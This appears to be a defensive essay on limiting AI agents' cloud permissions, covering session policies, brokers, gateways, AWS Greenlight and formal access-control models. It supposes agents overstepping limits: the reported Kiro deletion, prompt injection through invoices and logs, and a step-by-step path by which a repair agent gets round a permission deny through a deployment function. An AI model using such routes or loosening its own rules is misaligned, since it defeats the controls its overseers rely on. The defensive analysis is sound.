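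The documents have weaker protection than the database. The agent searches them under its own role, which can reach both departments' files, and adds a filter such as "department = Sales" to each search. AWS calls this "application-layer enforcement" because IAM cannot check what the filter contains. In AWS's example, ordinary code takes the department from the user's token, so a hidden sentence in a document could not directly change it. A bug in that code could still drop the filter and expose every document. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* ends with AWS's claim that no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass the boundaries. IAM enforces the boundary for the database, but the boundary for the documents depends on the agent's own code.

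For stricter separation, AWS suggests a separate document store for each department, each with its own access policy. This would help only if the agent also searched with credentials limited to the user's department. If the agent's own role could search both stores, the same bug could still expose both.

The assistant also reads sales data from Salesforce, which does not use AWS's permission system. AgentCore Identity exchanges the user's token for a Salesforce token, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules to that user. But AWS's instructions set the agent's token in this exchange to "None". By Descope's explanation, this is impersonation, because Salesforce receives no separate identity for the agent. Salesforce can presumably still tell which registered application made the request, because AgentCore Identity uses that application's secret. This falls short of the April announcement,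 which described a token that carries both identities.

On 29 November 2026, AWS announced a public preview of the IAM Credential Broker, a more general service for outside systems. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the broker obtains credentials for services such as Snowflake, Salesforce, Azure and Google Cloud through the login provider a company already uses. When an agent acts for a user, it can use only that user's permissions. The broker keeps the original credentials and gives the program a short-lived token, although it can also provide API keys for services that use them.

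A user approves access once through the broker, which then renews the tokens in the background so that the agent can finish its task without asking again. This suits an overnight job, but the company can learn little from the approval about what the agent does later. The finance manager might agree at 5 p.m. to let the agent compare invoices with Salesforce records, and the agent might misread an instruction at 3 a.m. while it still has her authority.

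### When the user has too many permissions

A user's authority works well as a limit on what a shared agent can access. If ten departments have 1,000 invoices each, an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to all of them can reach 10,000 invoices. If the agent instead acts with the authority of an employee who can see only one department's invoices, the attacker can reach 1,000.

The limit is only as tight as the employee's own permissions. The finance manager might still be able to delete the payments table because somebody gave her that permission during a data migration two years ago. She may have forgotten about it and is unlikely to use it by accident, but an agent acting for her could delete the table if it wrongly concluded that the data was corrupt.

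A service interruption at AWS in December 2025 raised this problem, although Amazon and the press disagree about its cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused it, citing four Amazon employees, according to The Stack. By Gizmodo's summary, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but here it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon, quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

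Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with a manual change. It called the interruption brief, without saying how long it lasted, and said no customer had contacted it about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

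In both accounts, the engineer had too many permissions, and by calling an AI tool's involvement a coincidence, Amazon concedes that one was involved. It is unclear from either account whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change by hand. But if an agent's only limit is its user's role, any mistake in that role carries over to the agent's access. If Kiro had also had its own limit against deleting live environments, it could not have deleted one, even with the engineer's extra permissions.

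Prompt injection is also more dangerous when an agent acts with its user's authority, because the finance manager may have much wider permissions than the invoice agent.

### When there is no user

The invoice agent does most of its work without anyone asking. It opens new files as they arrive, often at night, so there is no employee whose permissions could limit it. The company could use the finance manager's authority for every file, but that would have the same drawbacks as giving the agent an accountant's role, and the agent might stop working when she left the company.

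When an agent isn't acting for a user, the platforms use the agent's own identity. AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* documents a separate operation for this case, which takes the agent's registered name and no user token. Entra has a separate login process for autonomous agents, and Google lets an agent use its own authority. A company that runs any agents unattended therefore can't replace a narrow agent identity with user authority.

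### The overlap of both sets of permissions

When there is a user, the company can require both the agent and the user to have permission:

**effective access = (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the user may do)**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, or the actions that appear in both sets. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Agent | Finance manager | Sales representative | Agent acting for manager | Agent acting for representative |
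|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Read the supplier list | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Add payment rows | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Move invoices to the archive | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Delete payment rows | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Read salary records | no | yes | no | no | no |

The agent has four permissions and the finance manager has five, but when the agent works for her it can use only the three they share. Hidden instructions in an invoice can't make it delete payments or read salaries, although she can do both. The sales representative can use the agent to look up a supplier but can no longer learn the price.

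The database part of AWS's August design works this way. The agent takes on a role that can only read records, and the tag from the user's token limits which ones. A finance employee who can edit the table with another tool still can't edit it through the agent. AWS's example has no equivalent limit for Salesforce, so the company would have to restrict the registered application in Salesforce itself.

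The overlap can also block legitimate work. If the finance manager asks the agent to archive a paid invoice, the request fails because she has no access to the archive, even though the agent moves invoices there every night. The company could give her access, or let the archive tool always run under the agent's own identity. Choosing an authority for each tool resembles Hardy's solution for the compiler. The company should fix this choice in each tool's code, because hidden instructions could influence the model if it made the choice.

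During the night run, no user's permissions narrow the agent's, so the four permissions in its own column of the table have to be safe on their own. The company could also give the chat version a separate identity that can only read invoices and the supplier list. Then even the finance manager could not add a payment through the chat window, while the night version could still add rows as invoices arrive.

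## The case for short-lived credentials and rules enforced outside the agent

Even the night version of the invoice agent has more access than any one invoice requires. It only has to read one file to enter a bill, but its identity lets it read every file in the bucket. The gap is wider for an agent whose work varies more. Suppose the company adds a repair agent that investigates faults. On Monday it needs the payroll service's logs, and on Tuesday it needs to restart the web shop's server. Nobody can list next month's faults, so a fixed identity will either allow far more than the agent needs on most days or lack a permission it needs when a server fails. The alternative is to issue access for each task, let it expire, and have a component outside the agent check each action.

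Past activity is only a partial guide to what an agent will need. AWS suggests using IAM Access Analyzer to generate an agent's policy from its activity logs. A month of logs would probably cover the invoice agent's work. For the repair agent, the policy would omit access needed only for faults that had not happened yet, and it would include access that the agent had used by mistake.

### A session for one invoice

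On AWS, a program takes on a role by calling an operation named AssumeRole, which returns session credentials. The caller can attach a *session policy*, which narrows what those credentials allow:

**session permissions = (what the role may do) ∩ (what the session policy allows)**

A session policy can therefore remove permissions but never add any. If it allowed everything, the session would simply have the role's own permissions.

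The program that requests the credentials should not be the agent. The company can use a *broker*, a small piece of ordinary code that issues credentials to agents. For the file invoice-4417.pdf, the process might run like this:

1. The file arrives at 2:00 a.m., and the storage service sends its name to the broker.
2. The broker calls AssumeRole for the invoice agent's role. It attaches a session policy that names this one file, and asks for a lifetime of 15 minutes.
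3. AWS returns credentials that expire at 2:15, and the broker starts a copy of the agent with them.
4. The agent reads the file, checks the supplier and adds a row to the payments table. It finishes at 2:02.
5. Ordinary code moves the file to the archive, so the agent's session never needs that permission.

| Action | The role | The session for invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice files | every file | one file |
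| Read the supplier list | yes | yes |
| Add payment rows | yes | yes |
| Move invoices to the archive | yes | no |
| Delete payment rows | no | no |

An attacker who copies the credentials at 2:04 can use them for another 11 minutes. With a 60-minute lifetime, the upper end of AWS's advice, they would work for another 56. A stolen static key would not expire. The session policy also limits the attacker to one invoice, even though the bucket might hold 10,000.

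In the eleven minutes before the credentials expired, the attacker could still add 6,600 false rows to the payments table at ten requests a second. AssumeRole doesn't allow lifetimes below 15 minutes, so the company can't shorten this window much further, but it can make the credentials harder to use elsewhere. AWS recommends conditions that accept an agent's requests only from approved private networks or regions, or at approved times of day. With a network condition, copied credentials wouldn't work from the attacker's own computer, even before they expired.

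### What expiry does not prevent

Expiry protects against a thief with copied credentials but does little against prompt injection, because the hidden instructions arrive with the invoice and take effect at 2:01, while the session is valid. The session policy still stops the agent from reading other invoices, but it lets the agent add a false row.

Expiry also fails if the agent can renew its credentials. A program on a rented AWS server can usually fetch new credentials for the server's role from a local network address. If the invoice agent can run shell commands on a server that has the invoice role, it can fetch new credentials whenever the old ones expire. These would carry all of the role's permissions, since no broker has attached a session policy. The company should run the agent on a server whose role can do almost nothing, and write the invoice role's trust relationship so that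 only the broker can assume that role.

The repair agent's role stays broad in this design because a session policy can't add permissions, so the role has to cover every repair the company might want. Somebody or something also has to decide which of those permissions each session gets. For an invoice, the broker can work this out from the file name. For a vague fault report, the obvious candidate is the model, since it is investigating the fault, but it can request more access than the repair needs, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in a log file. If nobody can list an agent's needs in advance, that is a problem for per-task access too. A company can reduce the problem by sorting faults into types, writing a session policy for each, and having a person decide about any fault that doesn't fit a type.

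### Capabilities as an alternative to identities

Session credentials still belong to an identity, and every request the agent makes can use any permission in the session. If the broker gave one session access to two invoices to save time, instructions in the first invoice could make the agent misuse its access to the second.

Capabilities, the references that Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare, avoid part of this problem. A capability is an unforgeable token for a particular object and the actions allowed on it. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term before Hardy's paper, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities and can reach only what is on it. The invoice agent would start with no access and receive one token for reading invoice-4417.pdf and another for adding a single row. If hidden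 text told it to open invoice-4000.pdf, knowing the file's name would not help, because the agent would have no token for that file.

Saltzer and Schroeder compared the two approaches in their 1975 paper. In a list-based system, a guard checks each visitor's identity against a list of people allowed in. In a ticket-based system, the guard admits anyone with a valid ticket. Tickets are simple and quick to check, but a holder may be able to copy them or pass them on. It is also harder to cancel a ticket or find out who has one. An administrator who wants to know which agents can write to the payments table can read a list, but with tickets she would have to find every copy of every ticket.

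Short lifetimes reduce the cancellation problem, since a token that nobody can find will still expire. AWS presigned URLs are similar to capabilities. They are signed web links that let anyone who has the link fetch one stored file until a set time. An attacker could persuade an agent's model to put such a link in an email. To prevent this, ordinary code around the model can keep the tokens and give the model only short labels for them, so that the model has no tokens to leak. The model could still misuse a token through its label, for example by entering an attacker's figure in the one row it may add.

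### Approval by a person

Some tasks need a permission that the agent should not normally have. Under *temporary elevation*, the agent requests the permission, a person approves it, and it ends when the task does. Microsoft recommends extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. On AWS, a company can build temporary elevation on IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for staff, or write its own request system.

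How much an approval protects the company depends on what the person approves. Suppose the invoice agent finds 14 duplicate rows in the payments table. If the finance manager gives it delete access to the table for 15 minutes, it can delete any row, so it is safer for her to approve a single tool call that deletes only those 14. Ordinary code should copy the row numbers from that call onto her screen. If the model wrote the approval request instead, hidden text in an invoice could make it describe another supplier's unpaid bills as duplicates.

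Approvals also take time. If somebody spent 30 seconds checking each of 2,000 invoices a day, the checks would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, and the person would probably soon start approving invoices without reading them. If only 1% of the invoices needed approval, the checks would take ten minutes. Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, says in an interview in Lichtenberg (2026), *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?*, that human checks don't scale. He was promoting a product that would replace many of them. By this arithmetic, he is right if a person has to approve every step, but not if a person approves only rare deletions.

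### Gateways between the agent and its tools

A *gateway* is a program that receives an agent's tool calls, checks each one against a set of rules, and then forwards or refuses it. It can apply rules that the platform's permission system cannot, because it can read the inputs of the call. IAM can decide whether the invoice agent may add rows to the payments table. It cannot compare the amount in a row with a spending limit. A gateway could enforce this rule:

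**allow if (the supplier is on the approved list) AND (the amount is at most £5,000) AND (the invoice number is not already in the table)**

This would stop most of the 6,600 false rows, though an approved supplier could still inflate a bill to £4,999.

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent also has credentials for the database and can run shell commands, it can add a row directly, and the gateway's rules won't apply. To prevent this, the company has to give write access to the gateway's identity and remove it from the agent's.

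That makes the gateway's identity powerful. Each gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, works under a single role. If the company's five agents all used one gateway, that role might need all 20 of their permissions, as the shared role did. The gateway's rules would limit each agent to its own permissions, but a mistake in the rules could expose all 20. AWS therefore tells customers to grant the role only what the tools behind the gateway need, and to set up authentication for each tool separately. Microsoft says each tool should check permissions on every call instead of trusting an earlier component's check.

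### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for writing such rules and checking them mathematically. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default, and the company chooses which to allow. A language model then drafts rules from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Once they approve the rules, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source *sandbox* (an environment that restricts what a program inside it can reach).

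Greenlight checks the rules by *automated reasoning*, which uses logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. It covers every case in the model of the system, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. It looks for a counterexample, a sequence of permitted actions that leads to a forbidden result. For the invoice agent, it might find that one rule allows the agent to read salary records and another allows it to send email, so together they let it leak salaries. If the search rules out every counterexample, it proves that no sequence of permitted actions in the model leads to a forbidden result.

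AWS has made strong claims for the result. Preethi C N, its director of AgentCore, promises "100 percent enforcement" in Millward (2026), *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that the logic cannot be misinterpreted and that an agent cannot break a specified rule.

Garman's claim can hold only after somebody has turned the rule into logic. Suppose the company writes "never pay the same bill twice", and Greenlight translates this as "never add an invoice number that is already in the table". If a supplier sends invoice 4417 again as 4417-A, the agent follows the translated rule and the company pays twice. Staff can catch the bad translation in review, but the proof won't reveal it. As PCQuest points out, mathematical enforcement cannot make up for incomplete policies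 or wrongly defined permissions.

Bice was more careful than Garman. In *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, he says a proof applies only to the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. Greenlight can show that the legal and finance departments have asked for incompatible rules, but people have to settle the conflict. He declined to give a general estimate of how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules, although AWS mentioned minutes or hours in its announcement.

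AWS also argues that small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. (Garman put it at about 35%.) This calculation covers all mistakes, while Greenlight blocks only those that break a rule. The agent could still misread £1,200 as £1,500 and stay within its rules. If half of the agent's mistakes broke a rule and Greenlight blocked all of those, the chance of a run with no uncaught mistake would rise to about 61%. Even after Greenlight blocks a bad call, the agent still has to complete the task.

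The evidence so far comes from AWS and its partners, and none of the launch coverage reports an independent test. AWS says it has used automated reasoning for more than a decade, including to check who can access a storage bucket. That is good evidence for the method, but access policies already have an exact meaning, which a company's written procedures often lack. Millward reports that several consulting firms and software vendors have started to use Greenlight, and an executive at one of them, Presidio, describes its work as experimenting. Inside IT, a Swiss news site, discloses that AWS paid for its reporter's flight, hotel and meals at the launch.

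Enforcement outside the agent also predates Greenlight, although Garman's description of Greenlight gave TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* its title. A year earlier, AWS's *New Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Capabilities Power the Next Wave of Agentic AI* announced a feature called Policy that blocked unauthorised actions from outside an agent's code.

### Who controls the broker and the rules

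AWS says Greenlight's rules run where the agent cannot see or change them. But developers can use Greenlight through coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Amazon's Kiro, which suggest rules when the developer types "govern my agent". If a coding agent runs with an engineer's credentials, and those credentials allow it to approve and deploy rules, the agent may be able to loosen a rule without touching the sandbox. The company should therefore deny permission to deploy rules to every agent the rules restrict, and to any identity such an agent can use.

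The broker needs the same protection. To issue sessions for the company's five agents, it must be able to take on all five roles, so an attacker who controls it can use all 20 permissions and request new credentials as the old ones expire. The repair agent is a danger because its job might include fixing the broker. If it can edit the broker's code, it can remove the line that attaches the session policy, and every later session will have the full permissions of its role.

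## Why an agent should not control its own permissions

The repair agent's access to the broker's code is one case of a wider problem. If an agent can change the rules that restrict it, those rules don't effectively limit what it can do.

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent edit its own policy, so that engineers don't have to update it whenever somebody renames a folder. The policy still lists only the few permissions the agent needs for its work, but the agent can add any other with one request, so in effect it has every permission in the account. Hidden text in an invoice, which could already make the agent add a false payment, can now also make it open the payroll bucket. AWS lists running agents without a permission ceiling as a common mistake, because an agent that can create or modify policies can then raise its own privileges. Even without an attacker, an agent whose task fails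 with an access error may treat the error as a fault to fix, and editing the policy is the shortest fix.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give two reasons to doubt that an agent with a good record has earned some control over its own access. First, a good record is evidence that the agent uses its authority competently, but not that it resists prompt injection or will behave the same way after it gains a new tool or stores new instructions in its memory. Second, the agent often produces the record itself. If a coding agent gains more access by passing tests that it runs itself, it partly controls its own privileges. They conclude that a system may tie an agent's authority to its performance only below a limit that performance cannot change.

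### Two keys instead of one

The principle of least privilege already rules out self-grants for the invoice agent, since reading invoices doesn't require changing permissions. It doesn't rule them out for an agent that builds infrastructure, because each new service needs an identity with its own permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *separation of privilege* covers that case. A lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. For an agent, one key is the ability to request access and the other is the authority to grant it. If the agent has both, one deceptive invoice is enough to make it grant itself new access.

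Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish two ways to decide who may change a list of permissions. Under *self control*, the list itself names the people who may change it. Under *hierarchical control*, a higher list names them, and that list is controlled in turn by one above it. To find out whether the invoice agent could ever read the payroll bucket, an administrator therefore has to check whether the agent is on the bucket's list, whether it can change that list, whether it can change who may change the list, and so on up the hierarchy. Anyone who can change permissions at one level can give themselves access to everything below it.

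### Whether a right can ever leak

A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this kind of check into a mathematical question. They describe a system by an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each *subject* (a person or program that can act) and a column for each *object* (anything a subject can have rights over). Each cell lists the rights that one subject has over one object. Part of the company's matrix might look like this:

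| | Invoice bucket | Payments table | Payroll bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | add rows | none |
| Repair agent | none | none | none |
| Payroll manager | none | none | own, read |

The system also has a fixed set of commands that change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a series of simple steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might check that the giver owns a bucket and then add "read" to the receiver's cell for that bucket.

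A right *leaks* if a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it before. The starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can make that right leak. Read literally, this definition makes almost every useful system unsafe. Here, for example, the payroll manager can let anyone read the payroll bucket. Harrison and colleagues therefore remove the trusted subjects before they apply the test. Without the payroll manager, nobody in this matrix can give the invoice agent access to the payroll bucket, but the repair agent could if it also owned the bucket. The company should leave its agents in the matrix during the test, because an attacker may be able to control them through the text they read.

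No program can answer the safety question correctly for every system, which makes the question *undecidable*. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that an access matrix can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of states and rules. In the proof, each cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell and the machine's current state both become rights that a subject has over itself. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and adds others. When the head moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates a new subject.

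The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no program can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. A program that could answer the safety question for every system could also make that prediction, so no such program can exist. There is even one fixed set of commands for which no program can answer the question for every starting matrix.

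The question is decidable in principle for a real cloud account, which has a limited number of identities, but it can still be hard to answer. Even without commands that create anything, every known method for solving the general problem can take exponentially long. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for systems in which each command performs a single step, but they call such systems too restricted to be of interest, since creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two steps. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the analysis of this restricted case and corrected the proof. The main result doesn't rule out proving that a particular account is safe.

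### Take-grant

Researchers responded by studying systems with fixed, simpler rules. As the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in 1976 whose safety a program can check in time proportional to the size of the system. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, published a method of this kind. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws the system as a graph, with arrows that carry rights from one subject or object to another, and gives it four rules:

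- **Take:** if A has the right "take" over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- **Grant:** if A has the right "grant" over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- **Create:** A can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** A can give up rights that it has over something.

A program can check this system quickly because it only has to look for certain kinds of path in the graph, instead of trying long sequences of commands. A graph twice as large takes about twice as long to check. But the model can't express many ordinary restrictions. For example, a subject with "grant" over another can pass on any of its own rights, and an administrator can't limit it to passing on "read".

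Snyder also defines *theft*, in which a subject gains a right although nobody who had the right at the start grants it. He proves that a subject can steal a right exactly when it can acquire "take" over someone who already has that right. An owner may help by mistake, for example by passing on some other right, so theft is similar to the confused deputy problem. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act. A company could use this number to set priorities, since a path that one compromised agent can complete alone is more urgent than one that also needs the finance manager's help.

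Cloud permissions fit this style of analysis fairly well. *CloudLens* (2024) records them as triples, such as an identity, a permission and the data store it applies to, and claims that these can model most operations on AWS and Google Cloud.

### How an agent's access can grow

Besides making a self-grant, an agent can use an *indirect route*, a way to gain access without editing its own permissions. The main possibilities on a cloud platform are these:

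| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Editing its own policy | The invoice agent adds the payroll bucket to its policy. |
| Changing who may take on an identity | The repair agent adds itself to the trust relationship of the payroll role. |
| Attaching a stronger identity to a workload | The repair agent starts a server that runs as the payroll role and sends it commands. |
| Issuing new credentials | The repair agent creates an access key for the finance manager's account. |
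| Removing a ceiling or changing a tag | The repair agent detaches its own ceiling, or tags its role "finance". |
| Acting through another agent, a deployment pipeline or a human approver | The repair agent leaves instructions for the support agent, edits a file that the pipeline will install, or sends an engineer a misleading request. |

A rule against editing one's own policy closes a small part of this list. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find every way in which one entity can obtain permissions from another. They grouped the results into 219 templates, each of which names a type of source, a type of recipient and the operations that connect them:

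| Way of gaining permissions | Templates |
|---|---|
| Requesting them directly, for example by attaching a policy | 15 |
| Having another service grant them, for example through an automated deployment | 149 |
| Inheriting them, for example by joining a group | 6 |
| Running code under another identity | 42 |
| Creating or resetting another identity's credentials | 7 |

Direct requests make up only 7% of the templates. The figure is a count of the kinds of route and does not measure how often attackers use each one, but it suggests that an administrator who blocks only the obvious operations will miss most of the other routes.

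Some attacks use only permissions that already exist. In the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records, the attacker gained control of a server whose role was allowed to take on a second role, according to Hu and Khurshid. The second role could read the stored data.

Removing a ceiling differs from the five ways in their table because no permission passes from one identity to another. Instead, a permission that somebody granted earlier, but that the ceiling blocked, takes effect. This can't happen in the 1976 model, because its commands can check only whether a right is present, not whether one is missing, so deleting a right can't allow anything new. On a cloud platform, an agent can gain access by deleting a policy that contains an explicit deny.

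### A path through a deployment role

Suppose the company installs new services with a *function*, a small program that the platform runs on request. The function runs under a deployment role, which can change permissions because every new service needs a role of its own. Installations sometimes fail, so an engineer lets the repair agent edit the function's code. This creates the following path:

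**repair agent → (edits) → function → (runs as) → deployment role → (changes permissions of) → repair agent's role**

The company knows that agents shouldn't change permissions, so it adds an explicit deny for all permission changes to the repair agent's role. An attacker who has planted instructions in a log file can still lead the agent around it:

1. The agent tries to give itself access to the payroll bucket, and the platform refuses because of the deny.
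2. The agent adds a line to the function that grants the same access. The platform accepts the edit, because the agent is allowed to repair the function.
3. The function runs. The platform receives a permission change from the deployment role, which is allowed to make such changes, and accepts it.
4. The agent reads the payroll bucket under its own identity.

The deny worked as written. It applies to requests from the repair agent's role, but the successful request came from the deployment role. Adding a deny on the payroll bucket to the agent's role would not help much either, because the deployment role could remove it.

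*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this pattern *semantic privilege escalation*. The platform authorises each call separately, but the calls together have an effect that nobody meant to authorise. Checking one call at a time cannot detect the combined effect.

A program can detect it by working out everything the agent could eventually reach. Hu and Khurshid use a calculation of this kind, which starts from the current permissions, adds whatever those permissions make available, and repeats until nothing new appears:

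| Round | What the repair agent can use |
|---|---|
| Start | Editing the function |
| 1 | Everything the deployment role may do, including changing permissions |
| 2 | Every permission the deployment role can grant, including reading the payroll bucket |
| 3 | Nothing new |

In take-grant terms, the agent has the "take" right over the function, and the function has the "take" right over the deployment role. The agent can therefore get all of the role's rights by applying the take rule only twice.

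The company has to stop the agent from editing the function. If it instead stopped the deployment role from changing permissions, new services could no longer get their roles, and the agent could still do everything else the deployment role allows, such as deleting servers. The company also can't run the function under a weaker role, because the function needs the deployment role's permissions to do its job. If the function only restarted a web server, a weaker role would be the better solution, as long as the agent could not switch the function back to the stronger one. The repair agent can still diagnose failed installations and propose new code, but an engineer has to review and install it.

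Removing the repair agent's permission to edit the function is enough only if the agent has no other path to the deployment role. Suppose a deployment pipeline copies the function's code from a shared repository every night, and the agent can write to that repository. The agent could change the code there and reach the deployment role by morning. The company has to find and block every path from the agent to an identity that can change the agent's permissions.

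Software can do much of this search. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, report finding multi-step paths across tens of AWS accounts with hundreds of resources in under a minute. But Hu and Khurshid found that this method missed every route in which another service grants the permissions, a group that accounts for 149 of their 219 templates. They also found that none of the four earlier detectors they examined fully covered any of their five groups. Their own detector found every path the others missed, although they built most of the test set themselves. Of its 533 configurations, a language model generated 500, which were checked manually, and only two came from real companies. A clean result from any of these tools is useful evidence that no path exists, but not proof.

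### A complete ban

The strictest policy is to give an agent no permission that changes an identity binding, and no control over anything that has such a permission. This suits the invoice agent, because its job never requires a permission change. It is also the easiest policy to check. If only people the company trusts can add rights to the matrix, no right can leak, and the company does not have to answer the difficult general question.

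*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however well it reasons, and predicts that this protection will hold as agents become more capable. The argument is sound for that credential, but it doesn't cover an agent that can obtain a different one through a deployment pipeline. A more capable agent would probably be better at finding such a path.

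A ban slows work down when changing permissions is part of the agent's job. Suppose a build agent sets up 40 test environments a day, each with three new roles. Creating every role by hand, at five minutes each, would take an engineer ten hours a day. Zhang and Zhang warn that narrow, permanent limits eventually stop an agent from finishing useful work, or bring back constant requests for confirmation. To avoid these delays, engineers may give the build agent full administrator access as an exception.

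### Delegation under a ceiling

The company can instead let the build agent create roles, provided that every new role has a ceiling which the agent cannot change:

**permissions of a new role = (what the build agent grants it) ∩ (the ceiling)**

If the ceiling covers only test databases and test servers, the agent can write "full access" into a new role's policy and the role still won't reach the payroll bucket. All 120 roles a day can then go ahead without an engineer. The arrangement works only if the platform enforces several conditions together:

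- It refuses to create a role that lacks the ceiling.
- It does not let the agent edit the ceiling or detach it from any role, including the agent's own.
- It does not let the agent use, change or attach to a workload any stronger role that lacks the ceiling.
- It applies the same restrictions to every role the agent creates, so that the agent cannot escape them by acting through a new role.

If the company forgets the rule about stronger roles, the build agent can get around the ceilings on its new roles by starting a test server under the deployment role.

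Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed a ceiling of this kind, however its memory, tools or sub-agents change. The result holds if (1) a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action that matters, (2) each action does no more than the monitor expects, (3) every permission the agent uses or passes on stays under a ceiling that a user set, and (4) the agent cannot modify the monitor. The repair agent's path through the function breaks the second assumption, because a request to edit code ended up changing permissions.

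The main drawback is that the ceiling has to be wide enough for everything the agent might build. If the build agent creates ten kinds of service that need six different permissions each, the ceiling covers 60 permissions, and a mistake could give all 60 to a service that needs six. The company can reduce this risk by starting the agent with fewer permissions and adding more after successful work. But Zhang and Zhang point out that when the agent can produce the evidence of success itself, only the ceiling is guaranteed to limit an attacker. The company should therefore choose a ceiling as if the agent already had every permission under it.

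A ceiling also can't make the agent use its permissions sensibly. The build agent could still delete every test database. It could also copy data from a database it is allowed to read to a network address it is allowed to contact, since the proof doesn't cover information flowing between permitted actions. To limit the harm from changes in the agent itself, Zhang and Zhang propose suspending its authority whenever it changes in a way the original grant did not allow for. A new model provider or a move from testing to release might trigger a suspension, even if every action would still be under the ceiling.

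### Requests that somebody else decides

The repair agent's needs are too unpredictable for a ban and too varied for a narrow ceiling. It can request a permission and let somebody else decide whether to grant it, as under temporary elevation. This works best for permissions that the agent rarely needs and that could do serious damage, such as access to a live database during a fault.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea in 1975, the *prescript*, which is a rule that somebody has to follow before gaining access. Following the rule creates an opportunity for human judgement. Their examples for changes to permissions include recording who made the change, delaying it for a day, and waiting until a second principal requests the same change. A day's delay would be sensible before giving an agent permanent access to salary records, but not before giving it the access it needs to repair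 a web shop that is down. The company therefore also needs a fast procedure for emergencies, which attackers will prefer to use.

A second decision-maker helps only if it can catch what the first one misses. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1%. If both rely on the same planted line in a log file, that figure may stay close to 10%. Two agents that run the same model and read the same log are probably closer to 10% than to 1%, so a second agent is a poor substitute for a person or a fixed rule.

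A fixed rule can handle some requests without the delay. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that companies gave staff permissions by role because nobody could set them anew for every task, and that agents no longer need role-based permissions. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when somebody assigns the task. But the repair agent's tasks may quote text from outsiders, so the software has to base the permissions on the parts that a trusted person or program wrote.

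Giving up a permission needs less scrutiny than gaining one. Zhang and Zhang let an agent's authority shrink at any time and require evidence only when it grows. On a cloud platform, the agent should give up permissions by ending its session or asking the broker for a narrower one. If it could delete its own policies, it could also delete a policy that denies it access.

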